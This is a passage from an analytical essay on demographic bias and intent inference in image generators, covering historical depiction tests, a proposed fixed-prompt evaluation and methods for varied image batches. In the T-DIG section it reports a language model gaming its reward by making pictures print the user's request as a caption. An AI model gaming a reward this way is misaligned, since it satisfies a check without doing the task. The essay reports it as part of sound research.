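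Outputs can nevertheless rule out some explanations. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes a small test in April, with memory and personalisation turned off. The tester asked ChatGPT for one photorealistic image of each of eleven occupations, such as doctor, chef and janitor. Nine of the people looked white and seven were men. If a hidden rule had still been giving five ancestries equal probability, nine or more white people would have appeared in only about one in 53,000 such tests. Balestri's much larger audit also makes such a rule very unlikely in the system he tested, GPT Image 1.5, because software classed 96.9 percent of the people in its images as white.

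The tester then repeated the requests, adding their own diversity instruction, which asked ChatGPT to avoid stereotypes and "depict a representative person". Nearly every occupation now produced a woman, though the article is inconsistent about whether the line cook was one. Nine of the eleven people had racially ambiguous features, and nine had much the same short dark hair. With one image per prompt, this is only an illustration, but a plausible explanation is that each request ran in a new chat, so the system had no earlier picture to vary from. If one figure is the most likely response to "avoid stereotypes", that figure will keep appearing. A rule that picks an ancestry truly at random doesn't have this problem.

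### Historical scenes since 2025

OpenAI has published one later test of historical depiction, in the GPT-4o addendum. It used prompts, such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI considered the people's demographics settled even if the user didn't state them. The people's attributes matched expectations 92 percent of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97 percent for GPT-4o, which OpenAI described as saturating the evaluation.

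These scores are much higher than DALL-E 3's on DoFaiR, but the tests differ too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI chose cases with a single expected answer, while DoFaiR includes mixed groups and scores each picture on every racial category. OpenAI also mixed historical prompts with others, such as "a stereotypical Indian person", and didn't publish the full list or the number of prompts. The result would reassure a company checking for a repeat of the Gemini episode, but outsiders can't tell whether the other 3 percent were minor classifier errors or pictures of whole groups with the wrong appearance.

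A small error rate can still produce many wrong images. To take invented numbers, if a service received a million requests a day for pictures of people, and the historical record settled how the people should look in 1 percent of them, a 97 percent success rate on those requests would leave 300 wrong images a day. This may be why users could keep finding errors long after a company's own tests made the problem look solved.

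Under OpenAI's policy for reimagining requests, the model should follow the attributes a user specifies, even when this makes the picture historically inaccurate. A theatre company that writes "Black women" in its prompt should therefore get Black women. OpenAI's test covers only prompts that leave demographics unspecified, so its 97 percent result doesn't show how often the model follows such a request.

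*Synthetic History* (2025), an independent study by Maria-Teresa De Rosa Palmini and Eva Cetinic, covers a wider range of historical scenes, though in open models. The researchers used three diffusion models to generate 30,000 images of common human activities in different periods. They looked for modern objects in pre-modern scenes, compared the people's race and gender with what was historically plausible, and examined the visual style each model gave each period. They found anachronisms and implausible demographics. Those models don't search the web or reason about a prompt first, so the results can't be carried over to ChatGPT or Gemini.

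Complaints about commercial tools also continued. According to Popular AI, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly reported in September 2025 that it produced unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. If the report is right, this fault is more serious than a bad guess about details missing from a prompt, because the user had said what the pictures should show.

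Like the audits of default appearance, tests of historical scenes barely cover clothing. DoFaiR classifies only faces, so a picture of thirty-nine white men in 1850s top hats could get a perfect score. Retrieved text may not improve the clothes much, since an article about the signing is unlikely to describe buttons and cuffs. Image search could supply more detail, but there are no photographs of the event, and one of the best-known pictures of it, Christy's painting, dates from 1940. A model that copied the coats in the painting would also copy any mistakes Christy made.

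## Whether images test intent inference more sharply than text

The users who complained about Gemini's founders in 2024 could see at a glance what had gone wrong. If they had asked for two paragraphs about the signing instead, the text would probably not have mentioned anyone's skin tone, and they couldn't have told whether the system had misjudged what they wanted. It is tempting to conclude that images test intent inference more sharply than text does. The argument has three steps:

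1. A written answer can leave an attribute out, so a wrong assumption about it can stay hidden.
2. A picture of a person normally commits on the attribute.
3. Each picture therefore gives evidence about how the system fills the gap, while a written answer may give none.

### What each picture adds

Suppose a system writes 100 short descriptions of a person walking a dog and draws 100 pictures of the same scene. Ten descriptions mention the walker's skin tone, and 95 pictures show it. In both sets, nine in ten of the walkers whose skin tone is known have light skin. The text estimate rests on only ten people, so its margin of error is roughly 19 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for the pictures. An auditor would need 950 descriptions to get as many usable cases as the 100 pictures provide.

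Generating more descriptions would fix the shortage, but the ones that mention skin tone may still be unrepresentative. A language model trained on people's writing may leave out skin tone when it is seen as ordinary, as captions do, whereas a colour photograph shows it either way. If eight out of ten descriptions that mentioned skin tone said it was brown, the system might favour dark-skinned dog walkers, or it might mention skin mainly when it is dark.

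The weak point in the argument is that there may be no hidden assumption. Most people in the imagery studies left the person's clothes unspecified until someone asked about them, and a language model may likewise finish a story without settling the dog walker's skin tone. If the same system then draws the walker, random noise unrelated to what the user wanted may determine the skin tone. The picture is good evidence of the system's habits but much weaker evidence of a guess about what the user wanted.

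### Why one accurate picture proves little

A history teacher who asks for a picture of the delegates of 1787 wants a room full of white men, and a system that draws white men for every prompt will give her one. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only white people in Balestri's audit, so it would usually get the delegates' skin tone right even if it ignored the date.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, describe the same problem for text. A sensible answer may mean that the model worked out what the user wanted, or only that the wording resembled a familiar question with a conventional answer. They therefore compare a model's answers across prompts. Let *τ*(*p*) be the intent behind prompt *p*, and *π*(· | *p*) the distribution of responses that the model gives to it. A model that understands intent has to meet two conditions:

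- **Consistency:** if *τ*(*p*₁) = *τ*(*p*₂), then *π*(· | *p*₁) = *π*(· | *p*₂).
- **Sensitivity:** if *τ*(*p*₁) ≠ *τ*(*p*₂), then *π*(· | *p*₁) ≠ *π*(· | *p*₂).

Rephrasing a request should not change the distribution of answers, but changing its purpose should. Real outputs can't be expected to match exactly, so Kunievsky and Evans also give a looser version, in which an evaluator assigns a value to each response and the distributions of those values only have to be close. For the delegates, the evaluator could record just the apparent race and gender of the people, so that two pictures that differ only in their quills would count as the same.

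They applied the idea to five language models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, on tasks such as travel and finance. To get natural rephrasings, they translated each prompt through a series of languages and back into English. They then split the variation in the answers into a share due to the user's purpose, a share due to phrasing and a remainder. Purpose usually accounted for a larger share of the variation in larger models, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

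That split would need care with images, because a good system should draw many different dog walkers for the same prompt, so a large remainder wouldn't be a fault. Comparing distributions directly avoids this problem.

A finished picture doesn't reveal the intent behind it either. In *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), three models looked at 989 design templates and described the purpose and audience of each. All three scored almost the same, and the paper notes that several intentions can explain a single design.

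### A fixed prompt in changing contexts

An evaluator can test whether a system infers intent or applies a default by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the stated purpose. For example, the user could ask for "delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787" and add "for a history worksheet" in one condition, "for a poster of our colour-blind musical" in another, and nothing in a third. The worksheet request is for historical accuracy, while the poster request is for a reimagining, because colour-blind casting means choosing actors without regard to race.

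Four imaginary systems show what the test can distinguish. One always draws its default, which is white men. Another adds a diversity instruction to every prompt. A third picks at random between a historical cast and a varied one for each picture, and the last responds to the context. The invented figures are the percentage of pictures in which every delegate looks like a white man:

| Imaginary system | History worksheet | No context | Musical poster | Change, worksheet to poster (points) |
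|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always default | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Always diversify | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Context-sensitive | 95 | 90 | 10 | 85 |

An evaluator who tested only the worksheet would rank the always-default system first, slightly ahead of the context-sensitive one. An evaluator who tested only the poster would rank the always-diversify system first. In the last column, the context-sensitive system earns credit that the other three can't. The middle column has no agreed right answer, though a score near the worksheet's seems sensible for a prompt that includes a date.

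The measure in the last column is the change in the distribution of outputs between two contexts. If *p*ₐ(*v*) is the share of pictures with value *v* in context *a*, and *p*_b(*v*) the share in context *b*, then

*D*(*a*, *b*) = ½ Σ |*p*ₐ(*v*) − *p*_b(*v*)|

where the sum runs over all the values. *D* is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With only two classes of picture, it is just the difference between the two percentages, so the context-sensitive system scores 0.85.

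*D* does not measure direction, so a system that got the contexts backwards, recasting the delegates for the worksheet and drawing the historical ones for the musical, could also score 0.85. It would satisfy both of Kunievsky and Evans's conditions, which are meant to measure whether a model responds to intent, not whether it responds correctly. The evaluator therefore has to write down beforehand which way each context should move the distribution.

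The test needs many images because a single pair can give a misleading result. With one picture for each context, the context-sensitive system gets both right 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.90), but the random system does so 25 percent of the time. With ten pairs, the random system would get them all right only about once in a million attempts. Real systems will seldom be so easy to tell apart. If the true shares are near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 44 points with ten pictures per context and about 14 with 100. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 800 pictures per context.

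Small samples also push *D* upwards, because chance differences in either direction increase it. The random system ignores the context, but its *D* would average 0.18 with ten pictures per context and 0.06 with 100. The evaluator can estimate this baseline by comparing two sets of pictures of the same size from the same context.

Other words in the context could also shift the distribution. "Poster" may bring in a different style of picture with a different mix of people, so the evaluator should add a condition such as "for a poster advertising a history lecture", which has the same format but calls for accuracy. A system might also react to "colour-blind" as it would to a diversity instruction. A harder version would leave the phrase out and have the user describe the cast earlier in the conversation. Plitsis and colleagues found that phrases such as "with intense focus" shifted the share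 of men, which is a good reason to try several wordings for every context.

The company's own instructions also matter. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found a markedly stronger demographic skew in image generators that use a large language model to interpret the prompt than in ones that don't. Removing their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell the language model how to expand a request, weakened the gender associations in the encoded text. Outsiders can't see whether a company has changed these instructions from one day to the next, so it is safer to alternate the contexts than to run them on different days.

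The same design can test the dog walker's attributes one at a time. "For a leaflet on staying active after seventy" should make the walker older, and "for a picture book about a girl and her first puppy" should make her a child. Neither context gives a reason to change her skin tone, so if that shifts along with her age, the system is probably following an association in its training data. Clothing could be tested with a different pair of contexts, such as an advertisement for umbrellas and one for sun cream.

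### Making text commit

One objection is that text can also be made to specify details about a person that the prompt leaves out. A Russian past-tense verb may reveal the dog walker's gender, and a name suggests much more. An evaluator could also ask the model outright whether the person in the story is Black or white, young or old.

Models sometimes answer questions of this kind even when nothing justifies an answer. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji report 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials, in which GPT-4o reliably judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces.

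A direct question has to mention the attribute being tested. A model trained to be careful about race may answer "it could be anyone" because the question mentions race, so the answer is weak evidence of what the model would have written unprompted. Answers to direct questions also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on one part of a benchmark about when a model should treat groups differently ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 22 combinations of prompt wording, even after averaging over repeated runs.

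When a prompt doesn't mention attributes such as skin tone or age, the resulting picture still shows nearly all of them. This makes images useful for testing how a model infers intent, but text can be used the same way. An evaluator could ask a chatbot for casting notes or a brief for an illustrator without mentioning those attributes.

Prompt rewriters already produce text like this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instructs a language model to write a complete description of the image in 100 to 180 words, filling in the most likely choice for anything visually important that the user hasn't specified. Such a description may well commit to as many attributes as a picture does.

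How sharply a task tests intent inference depends on whether it calls for a complete description of how someone looks, as a drawing nearly always does and most writing doesn't. Where a system rewrites prompts and the evaluator can read the result, the rewritten prompt is in some ways better evidence than the image. An evaluator can read "a white man in his fifties" without a classifier, and the phrase shows what the language model chose before the image model could draw something else. But a rewriter can still leave out skin tone, and then only the picture will show what the user gets.

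### Refusals, failed drawings and missing knowledge

A system may return no picture, as Nano Banana 2 did for about a fifth of the requests in IMPLICIT-Bench. Refusals would only shrink the sample if they were spread evenly across contexts, but a company's filters may well block a request to recast the founders more often than a request for a worksheet. Suppose the system refuses 20 of 100 poster requests and recasts the delegates in 72 of the 80 pictures it returns. It has recast the delegates in 90 percent of the pictures, but the share for all 100 requests could be anywhere from 72 to 92 percent, depending on what the missing pictures would have shown, so an honest report would give that range.

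Drawing failures are harder to spot. Besides falling back on its default when it should recast the delegates, a system may take "for a history worksheet" literally and draw a sheet of paper with blanks to fill in. Dai and colleagues deal with off-topic pictures by giving credit only to those that still depict the prompt. With *Y* equal to 1 if a picture does and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* its stereotype score from 0 to 5, their combined score is

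*S* = 100 × average of *Y*(1 − *b*/5)

Prompts that name an attribute also show whether a contrast is testable. If the model can draw both attributes and the judge can recognise them, a request for either one should succeed. For gender, both requests succeeded from the same starting noise in only 53 percent of cases by one judge's labels and 44 percent by the other's. For the scenes labelled "race", the figures were 35 and 27 percent.

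An evaluator can apply the same check to the fixed-prompt test by adding two control prompts that state the cast, one asking for white men and the other for a mixed group. Suppose the share of all-white, all-male pictures differs by 60 points between the two controls, and by 45 points when only the context changes. Context then produces three-quarters of the shift that explicit instructions produce. Without the controls, an evaluator would compare the 45 points with a possible 100 and attribute the whole shortfall to inference, when part of it comes from the system's failure to draw the cast it was given.

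A model that lacks the relevant facts can also appear to fail at inference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half of a text benchmark because a wrong answer there could mean either that the model lacks the facts or that it fails to recognize when they matter. Delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention are a fairly safe choice for an image test, since most language models can name the signers of the Constitution, but an obscure medieval guild would not be, since a model may lack facts about its members.

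Even a *D* of zero wouldn't prove that the system had failed to infer anything. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested small language models on messages that shared the same object in different circumstances. A birthday present for the sender's mother calls for appreciation, while a piece for a portfolio calls for criticism, though neither message explicitly asks for either. A probe trained on warmly worded messages to read the intent from the model's internal activity still worked on neutral ones, scoring 0.63 for one model and 0.83 for another. According to the paper's subtitle, models represent intent "more reliably than they act on it". An image system could have the same gap, especially if one model reads the conversation and another draws. But users see only the picture, so an inference that doesn't affect it doesn't help them.

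### When the user has no preference

If the user cares only about the autumn leaves, a benchmark that marked one skin tone as correct for the dog walker would measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about their own labels, which record stereotypes and do not define a correct mix of people.

An evaluator can handle this by scoring only the attributes that the context gives the user a reason to care about. The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* follows a similar principle. It has a full description of the wanted image and is instructed to report no preference when asked about anything the description doesn't cover.

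The remaining attributes can still be checked for stability. If the user adds "please make it square", the people in the pictures should stay much the same. Judging whether their overall mix is good requires choosing a reference distribution, which cannot be inferred from a user who has no preference.

### Altered faces and hidden associations

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) has a result that looks like strong support for the argument from visibility. The paper was accepted for EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, and tests OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

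The researchers showed Gemini and GPT a sample of 150 AI-generated faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both consistently refused, usually explaining that appearance can't show a person's sexual orientation. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92 percent of the time and GPT 91 percent. The researchers then took 1,002 generated faces and asked the systems to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, combined with either "gay" or "straight", for a total of 8,016 requests per system. Gemini produced all but five of the pictures, and GPT produced 76 percent.

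The instructions ruled out extra people, flags and symbols because the systems had added romantic partners and rainbow pins in a pilot. To test whether the "gay" and "straight" faces still differed, the researchers trained image classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers were right 83 to 88 percent of the time, but performed at about chance when separating two batches made with the same label. The fixed-prompt test needs this same baseline. On equal-sized sets, the best possible classifier is right (1 + *D*)/2 of the time, so these accuracies imply a *D* of at least 0.66 to 0.76. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for zoom, background and expression. Skin and hair contributed most to the classification, and hair mattered more for female-presenting faces than for male-presenting ones.

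The systems declined to put an association into words and then drew it. In *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’ features*, KhudaBukhsh asks what it means for a model to draw a trait after answering that the trait can't be seen. The most likely explanation is that the refusal and the drawing come from different training. Developers trained the systems to refuse one kind of question, but that training didn't remove the associations.

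This is evidence of hidden associations, not of intent inference. Every request stated the attribute, so the systems only had to make the label visible, not infer whether the user wanted a gay or a straight person. A system that couldn't infer a user's purpose could behave the same way.

The study also doesn't cleanly compare pictures with text, because the written task was to judge a fact about somebody, while the visual task was to depict a type. The researchers also gave the models a written task closer to depiction. They showed the models the altered faces, without the labels, and asked for a short character sketch of each person for a novel. The associations then appeared in text as well. Jobs in fashion and theatre turned up more often for faces altered to look gay, and contact sports for those altered to look straight.

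The study does show that a difference can be present in pictures without being easy to see. Dai and colleagues' general-purpose judges answered "neither" for more than 90 percent of neutral pictures in scenes about sexual orientation, while the classifiers in *Physiognomy Revisited* learned from thousands of examples of a single contrast. Pictures may therefore carry associations that a user looking at just one would never notice, which weakens the idea that images make assumptions easy to see.

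Its refusal figures also matter for the fixed-prompt test. GPT refused "gay" requests more often than "straight" ones, and Asian and Hispanic requests more often than Black or white ones. It sometimes refused a request and then complied with the identical one, so an evaluator who tried each request only once would record some refusals that a second attempt would reverse.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

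Several recent benchmarks vary the context of an image request, but they define context differently. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in method. It keeps a person's occupation fixed and varies the place and activity, so that a doctor might be examining a patient or exercising in a park. The study used 1,656 prompts covering 92 occupations to generate 66,240 images with four open models, and compared how often each attribute appeared in each condition.

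Gender barely changed between conditions. Dancers were women in 98 to 100 percent of pictures, depending on the model, and that share changed by at most 4 percentage points. This isn't a failure of inference, because moving a dancer to a park gives no reason to change the dancer's gender. Clothing is a better test, because people dress differently away from work. Pharmacists wore coats in 31 to 50 percent of pictures, and in each model that share changed by less than 5 percentage points when the setting had nothing to do with pharmacy. Age was the most uniform attribute. On a scale from 0 (an even spread over the possible values) to 1 (the same value in every picture), age band scored 0.98 across all occupations.

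*ContextBias* uses many images and compares distributions, as the fixed-prompt test requires. But its contexts are places and activities to be drawn, so the prompt changes with the context, and no prompt includes the picture's purpose. IMPLICIT-Bench tests whether a system follows an attribute stated in the prompt, so it doesn't test how the system infers an unstated one.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing when variety is wanted. Its benchmark, DivBench, has 60 short prompts with 100 images for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", leave gender and race open. DivBench assigns a gender to another 20, such as "pope", and a race to the last 20, such as "samurai". Precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall is the share of the groups fitting the prompt that are shown. A system that always draws its default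 has high precision and low recall, while one that always diversifies has the reverse.

Most of the systems Friedrich and colleagues tested had high precision and low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but added variety where it didn't belong. They then applied three remedies to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering every picture towards a random gender and race also produced misplaced variety. Results were better when a language model first worked out which attributes the prompt left open, and adding the model's conclusions to the prompt gave the best precision and recall.

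DivBench would catch three of the four imaginary systems, but it assigns one answer to each prompt regardless of the user's purpose. It would count an image of a female pope as too much diversity, even if a theatre company wanted one. Some of the assigned answers are also debatable, such as the fixed race for "olympic medal winner".

Other benchmarks test whether a system can infer something the prompt implies. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) includes prompts that hint at an object or depend on a law of physics, and it checks each picture against one intended meaning. *AtelierEval* (2026) tests the people and language models that write image prompts, giving them requests that contain background chatter and implied needs, such as a target audience. *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs* (2026) and *IMUG-Bench* (2026) cover longer conversations, where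 a later image has to use something from an earlier turn. A system that passed them could perhaps find the theatre company's cast list ten messages back. To pass the harder version of the fixed-prompt test, it would also have to recognise that the list matters for the poster.

The fixed-prompt design already exists for text. *DRInQ* (2026) has 300 questions that a speaker might use to hint at something else. Each question comes with at least five possible intentions and three scenarios for each, and the model has to choose what the speaker is implying. The choices include the question's default meaning, so a model that ignored the scenario would keep picking it and lose marks. The always-default system would fail here for the same reason it scores zero in the table.

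*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) provides a matching way to score models, again for text. One of its measures tests whether a model can treat groups differently at all, and the other tests whether it does so only when it should. A model that always treats groups differently can do well on the first but not the second.

None of these image benchmarks keeps the prompt fixed while changing what the user wants the picture for. Building one would require few new methods. It could use the structure of *DRInQ*, the comparison of distributions from *ContextBias*, and the prompts from DivBench unchanged, with each prompt presented once for a worksheet, once for a musical, and once with no stated purpose.

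## Whether a varied batch avoids the guess

A system that can't tell which picture a user wants could return several different ones and let the user choose. Hutchinson and colleagues call this policy *Ambiguity In, Diversity Out*. The system returns a batch whose images together cover the range of things the prompt could mean, so a request for "a boss" would bring back pictures of many different people. This is easier in one respect than returning a single picture, because the batch succeeds if any one of its images falls inside the user's acceptable set *A*.

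Hutchinson and colleagues proposed the policy because a single picture often cannot preserve an ambiguity in words. One picture can hardly leave open whether the cat or the mouse is on the skateboard, but three pictures can show the cat on it, the mouse on it, and both. The dog walker could look many more ways than that. The researchers leave open how to measure the diversity of a batch in a socially appropriate way, and which possibilities the batch should include. They also note that a system could combine their two policies, returning varied faces for "a boss" alongside a stick figure or a picture with the face hidden.

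### Why running the prompt again often isn't enough

The simplest way to make a batch is to run the same prompt several times with fresh random noise. If a value appears in each picture with probability *q*, and the pictures are independent, a batch of *n* pictures contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In Balestri's audit, software classed about 4 percent of the people in Nano Banana's pictures as something other than white. With *q* = 0.04, a batch of four has a 15 percent chance of including such a person, and a batch of eight has a 28 percent chance. A user would need 74 pictures to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

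The figures are worse for particular groups. The software classed none of Nano Banana's 1,600 people as Black. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19 percent, but even at that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 batches of four would include a Black dog walker.

Balancing the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a model drew men and women equally often, one in eight batches of four would show only one gender. If it drew four racial groups equally often, a batch of four would include all of them just 9 percent of the time (4!/4⁴). Assigning a different group to each picture would include all four every time, with the same overall proportions. A system therefore has to plan the pictures together to vary a batch reliably.

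### Writing a different prompt for each picture

One way to plan a varied batch is to vary the prompts. *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (Datta, Ku and colleagues, 2023) proposed a language model that turns a short query into a set of fuller prompts, from which an image model produces more varied pictures. "A person walking a dog" might become, for example, a teenager with a greyhound on a beach and an old man with a terrier in the snow. This form of prompt rewriting has variety across the batch as one of its aims.

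Someone or something still has to choose what the language model varies. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for artists and designers that automatically looks for features a model's pictures all share, varies those features, and learns from the user's feedback. If every dog walker came out young and white, such a tool might pick out age and skin tone, but it might also pick out the leash on every dog, which the user may not want to change.

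Users also disagree about what should vary. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) showed participants images for "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One participant wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted their ethnicity to vary. A batch of four that varied only ethnicity would not have given two of these three users the variation they wanted.

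Khanuja and colleagues' system, also called T-DIG, lets the user decide what should vary. It first shows an ordinary batch. A user who finds it too uniform types an attribute to vary, such as "the walker's age", or picks a suggestion. A language model then writes 2, 4, 8 or 16 prompts that differ in that attribute, and an image model generates a picture from each. The user can accept the new batch or repeat the process.

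The researchers trained the language model by rewarding variety in the requested respect. They used the Vendi score, which converts the similarities between pictures into an effective number of different ones. For a batch of *K* pictures with Vendi score *VS*, the reward for variety is

*D*ₐ = (*VS* − 1) / (*K* − 1)

Four pictures of walkers of the same age would have a *VS* of 1 for age and receive a score of 0, no matter how much their coats differed. Four pictures that differed completely in the requested attribute would receive a score of 1. Two matching pairs that had nothing in common with each other in that attribute would have a *VS* of 2 and receive a score of one third.

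Rewarding variety alone would have side effects, so the researchers added several penalties. Without a penalty for length, the language model wrote overly detailed prompts, and the pictures began to differ in ways the user hadn't requested. Another penalty lowered the reward when pictures matched the original prompt less well than ordinary samples did. A prompt could avoid that penalty by causing the image model to print the user's request as a caption inside the picture, so the researchers also penalised pictures that scored poorly on a model of human preferences.

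In tests on 405 requests from 58 participants, T-DIG produced 2.3 times as much of the requested kind of variety as independent sampling, on average across four open image models. The match with the original prompt fell by less than 2 percent. A language model given the same instructions but not trained for the task achieved roughly half of the gain, so much of the improvement came from telling the model what to vary.

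T-DIG's training gave it little chance to learn when variety is unwelcome. The researchers kept a training prompt only if a language model could name at least three meaningful ways to vary it, and they removed prompts that depicted named real people. The penalty for straying from the prompt may not help much with history either. A model checks whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and it might well accept a racially mixed group in knee breeches signing a parchment as "delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787".

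### Choosing a group from many candidates

A system can also generate more pictures than it needs and select a varied group. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, start with up to 128 candidates and choose four. Let *uᵢ* measure how well picture *i* matches the prompt, and *bᵢⱼ* how different pictures *i* and *j* look. The method picks the group that maximises

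Σ *uᵢ* + *λ* Σ *bᵢⱼ*

where the first sum runs over the pictures in the group, the second runs over every pair, and *λ* sets how much variety counts.

Finishing all the candidates would be slow, so while they are still partly noise, the program estimates what each one will look like and drops the less useful ones as it goes. For 64 candidates and 20 steps, this takes 184 runs of the network instead of 1,280.

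A large pool is much more likely to contain rare values. With *q* = 0.04, a pool of 128 has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one picture with the rare value, compared with 15 percent for a batch of four. But the program may not select that picture. When Parmar and colleagues asked for "a giant neon rose", ordinary sampling gave four red roses in similar poses. Selecting for differences in colour gave blue, orange and pink roses, while selecting by a general measure of visual difference gave new poses and camera angles. For the dog walker, selecting by the general measure might similarly give four white men seen from different angles.

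The early selection may add to this problem. In the multi-step models, scores based on the unfinished pictures after five steps had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the final scores. But those scores cover the whole picture, and Zaleska and colleagues, using probes on an older model, couldn't detect gender or age reliably until about step 15. The program might therefore discard the only picture of an old dog walker before his age could raise the picture's score.

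Selection also can't supply anything missing from the pool. One of the models drew only red cars when asked for a Ferrari, so the method could vary their poses but not their colour. The same model drew only black-and-white pictures when asked for Albert Einstein. The same limitation would apply to a model that almost never draws Black dog walkers, though a prompt that explicitly asks for one might succeed.

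### What people were asked about batches

Parmar and colleagues collected 23,226 judgments from online workers. Some workers chose the more varied of two batches of four pictures, and others chose the better of two single pictures. On the model FLUX.1 Dev, workers preferred group selection to weakening classifier-free guidance, a simple way to get more variety, 88 percent of the time for variety and 86 percent for quality. They preferred it to a method that applies guidance during just some of the steps only 53 percent of the time for variety.

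Khanuja and colleagues had separate raters score pairs of batches on how much they varied in the requested respect and how well they matched the prompt. The raters found T-DIG's batches more varied than a competing method's in 64 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the method and image model. The competing methods could not take the user's request into account, which put them at a clear disadvantage.

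These results show that people notice the added variety, but not that they want it. Workers told to choose the more varied batch will do so even if they would prefer four similar pictures. T-DIG's participants said what they wanted to change, but the interface invited such requests, so they are weak evidence of how many users would leave a batch alone. Neither study measured how users feel about variety in people's gender, skin tone or age, or how a history teacher reacts when three pictures of a signing are accurate and a fourth shows the signers recast.

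### Lessons from ambiguous web searches

Search engines faced a similar problem earlier. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, give the example of the query "Flash", which could mean Adobe's software, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in England. They propose choosing the set of results that gives the average user the best chance of finding at least one useful page.

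In terms of images, let *P*(*c*) be the probability that the user has intention *c*, and *V*(*i*, *c*) the probability that picture *i* satisfies a user with that intention. The chance that a batch *S* satisfies the user is

*P*(*S*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × [1 − Π (1 − *V*(*i*, *c*))]

The product is the chance that every picture in the batch fails for intention *c*, assuming the failures are independent. The sum weights this chance by how likely each intention is.

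Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, so Agrawal and colleagues add one result at a time, always choosing the one most likely to satisfy users not satisfied by the earlier ones. This method finds the best set when each result suits only one intention. Otherwise, it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score.

Suppose 90 percent of the people who type the 1787 prompt want accuracy and 10 percent want a reimagining, and each picture of the right kind satisfies its user 70 percent of the time. The gain from each possible next picture is then:

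| Position | Gain from another accurate picture | Gain from another reimagined picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.070 | Accurate |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.070 | Accurate |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.070 | Reimagined |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.021 | Accurate |

The batch of three accurate pictures and one reimagined picture satisfies 94.6 percent of users, compared with 89.3 percent for four accurate ones. The third accurate picture adds little because most users who want accuracy already have what they need. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point about searches for "Flash". If 60 percent of searchers want the software, giving it six of the ten results is wasteful once the first has led them to Adobe's site.

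But the formula doesn't always favour variety. If each picture satisfied its user only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the hands or the room often came out wrong, the formula would give all four places to accurate pictures. An image generator that often makes mistakes may need to use the whole batch for the most common intention.

The formula requires knowing how common each intention is. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a search engine can estimate this from usage statistics. An image company could count which pictures people download, but the counts would be distorted because people can't download kinds of pictures the system never offers. The formula also leaves out any harm from unwanted results. Someone looking for Adobe's software loses only a moment skipping a link to Flash Gordon, but the reaction to Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers suggests that an unwanted picture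 can do more harm than that.

### Which attributes should vary

For the dog walker, most attributes could vary without causing much trouble, but a small batch can't cover every combination. Two genders, three age bands and four racial categories make 24 combinations, even before counting differences in clothing. If users were equally likely to want each of them, a batch showing four different combinations would include the one the user wanted 17 percent of the time.

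A batch needs far fewer pictures to cover each value than to cover each combination. Four pictures could show a young Black woman, a middle-aged white man, an old Asian woman and a young Latino man. Together they include both genders, all three age bands and all four racial categories. A user with no preference would probably find a picture she liked, and a user who wanted a range would get one. But the woman thinking of her white grandfather would find a middle-aged white man and an old Asian woman, and no old white man.

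The designer may also need variety in other things, such as whether the dog walker is on the left or right of the frame. A batch that changes the person, street, weather and camera angle all at once makes it hard to compare people. A designer who likes the coat in the woman's picture and the street in the man's has no single picture with both. T-DIG avoids some of this problem by starting every picture in a batch from the same random noise, so that the differences come from the prompts, but the user has to say which differences matter.

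### Which proportions the batch should match

A system that varies an attribute needs a target distribution. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 and found that most studies used either equal shares for each group or shares taken from real-world statistics. It describes these targets as "largely undefended". Researchers often measured how far a model was from an even split between men and women without explaining why an even split was right.

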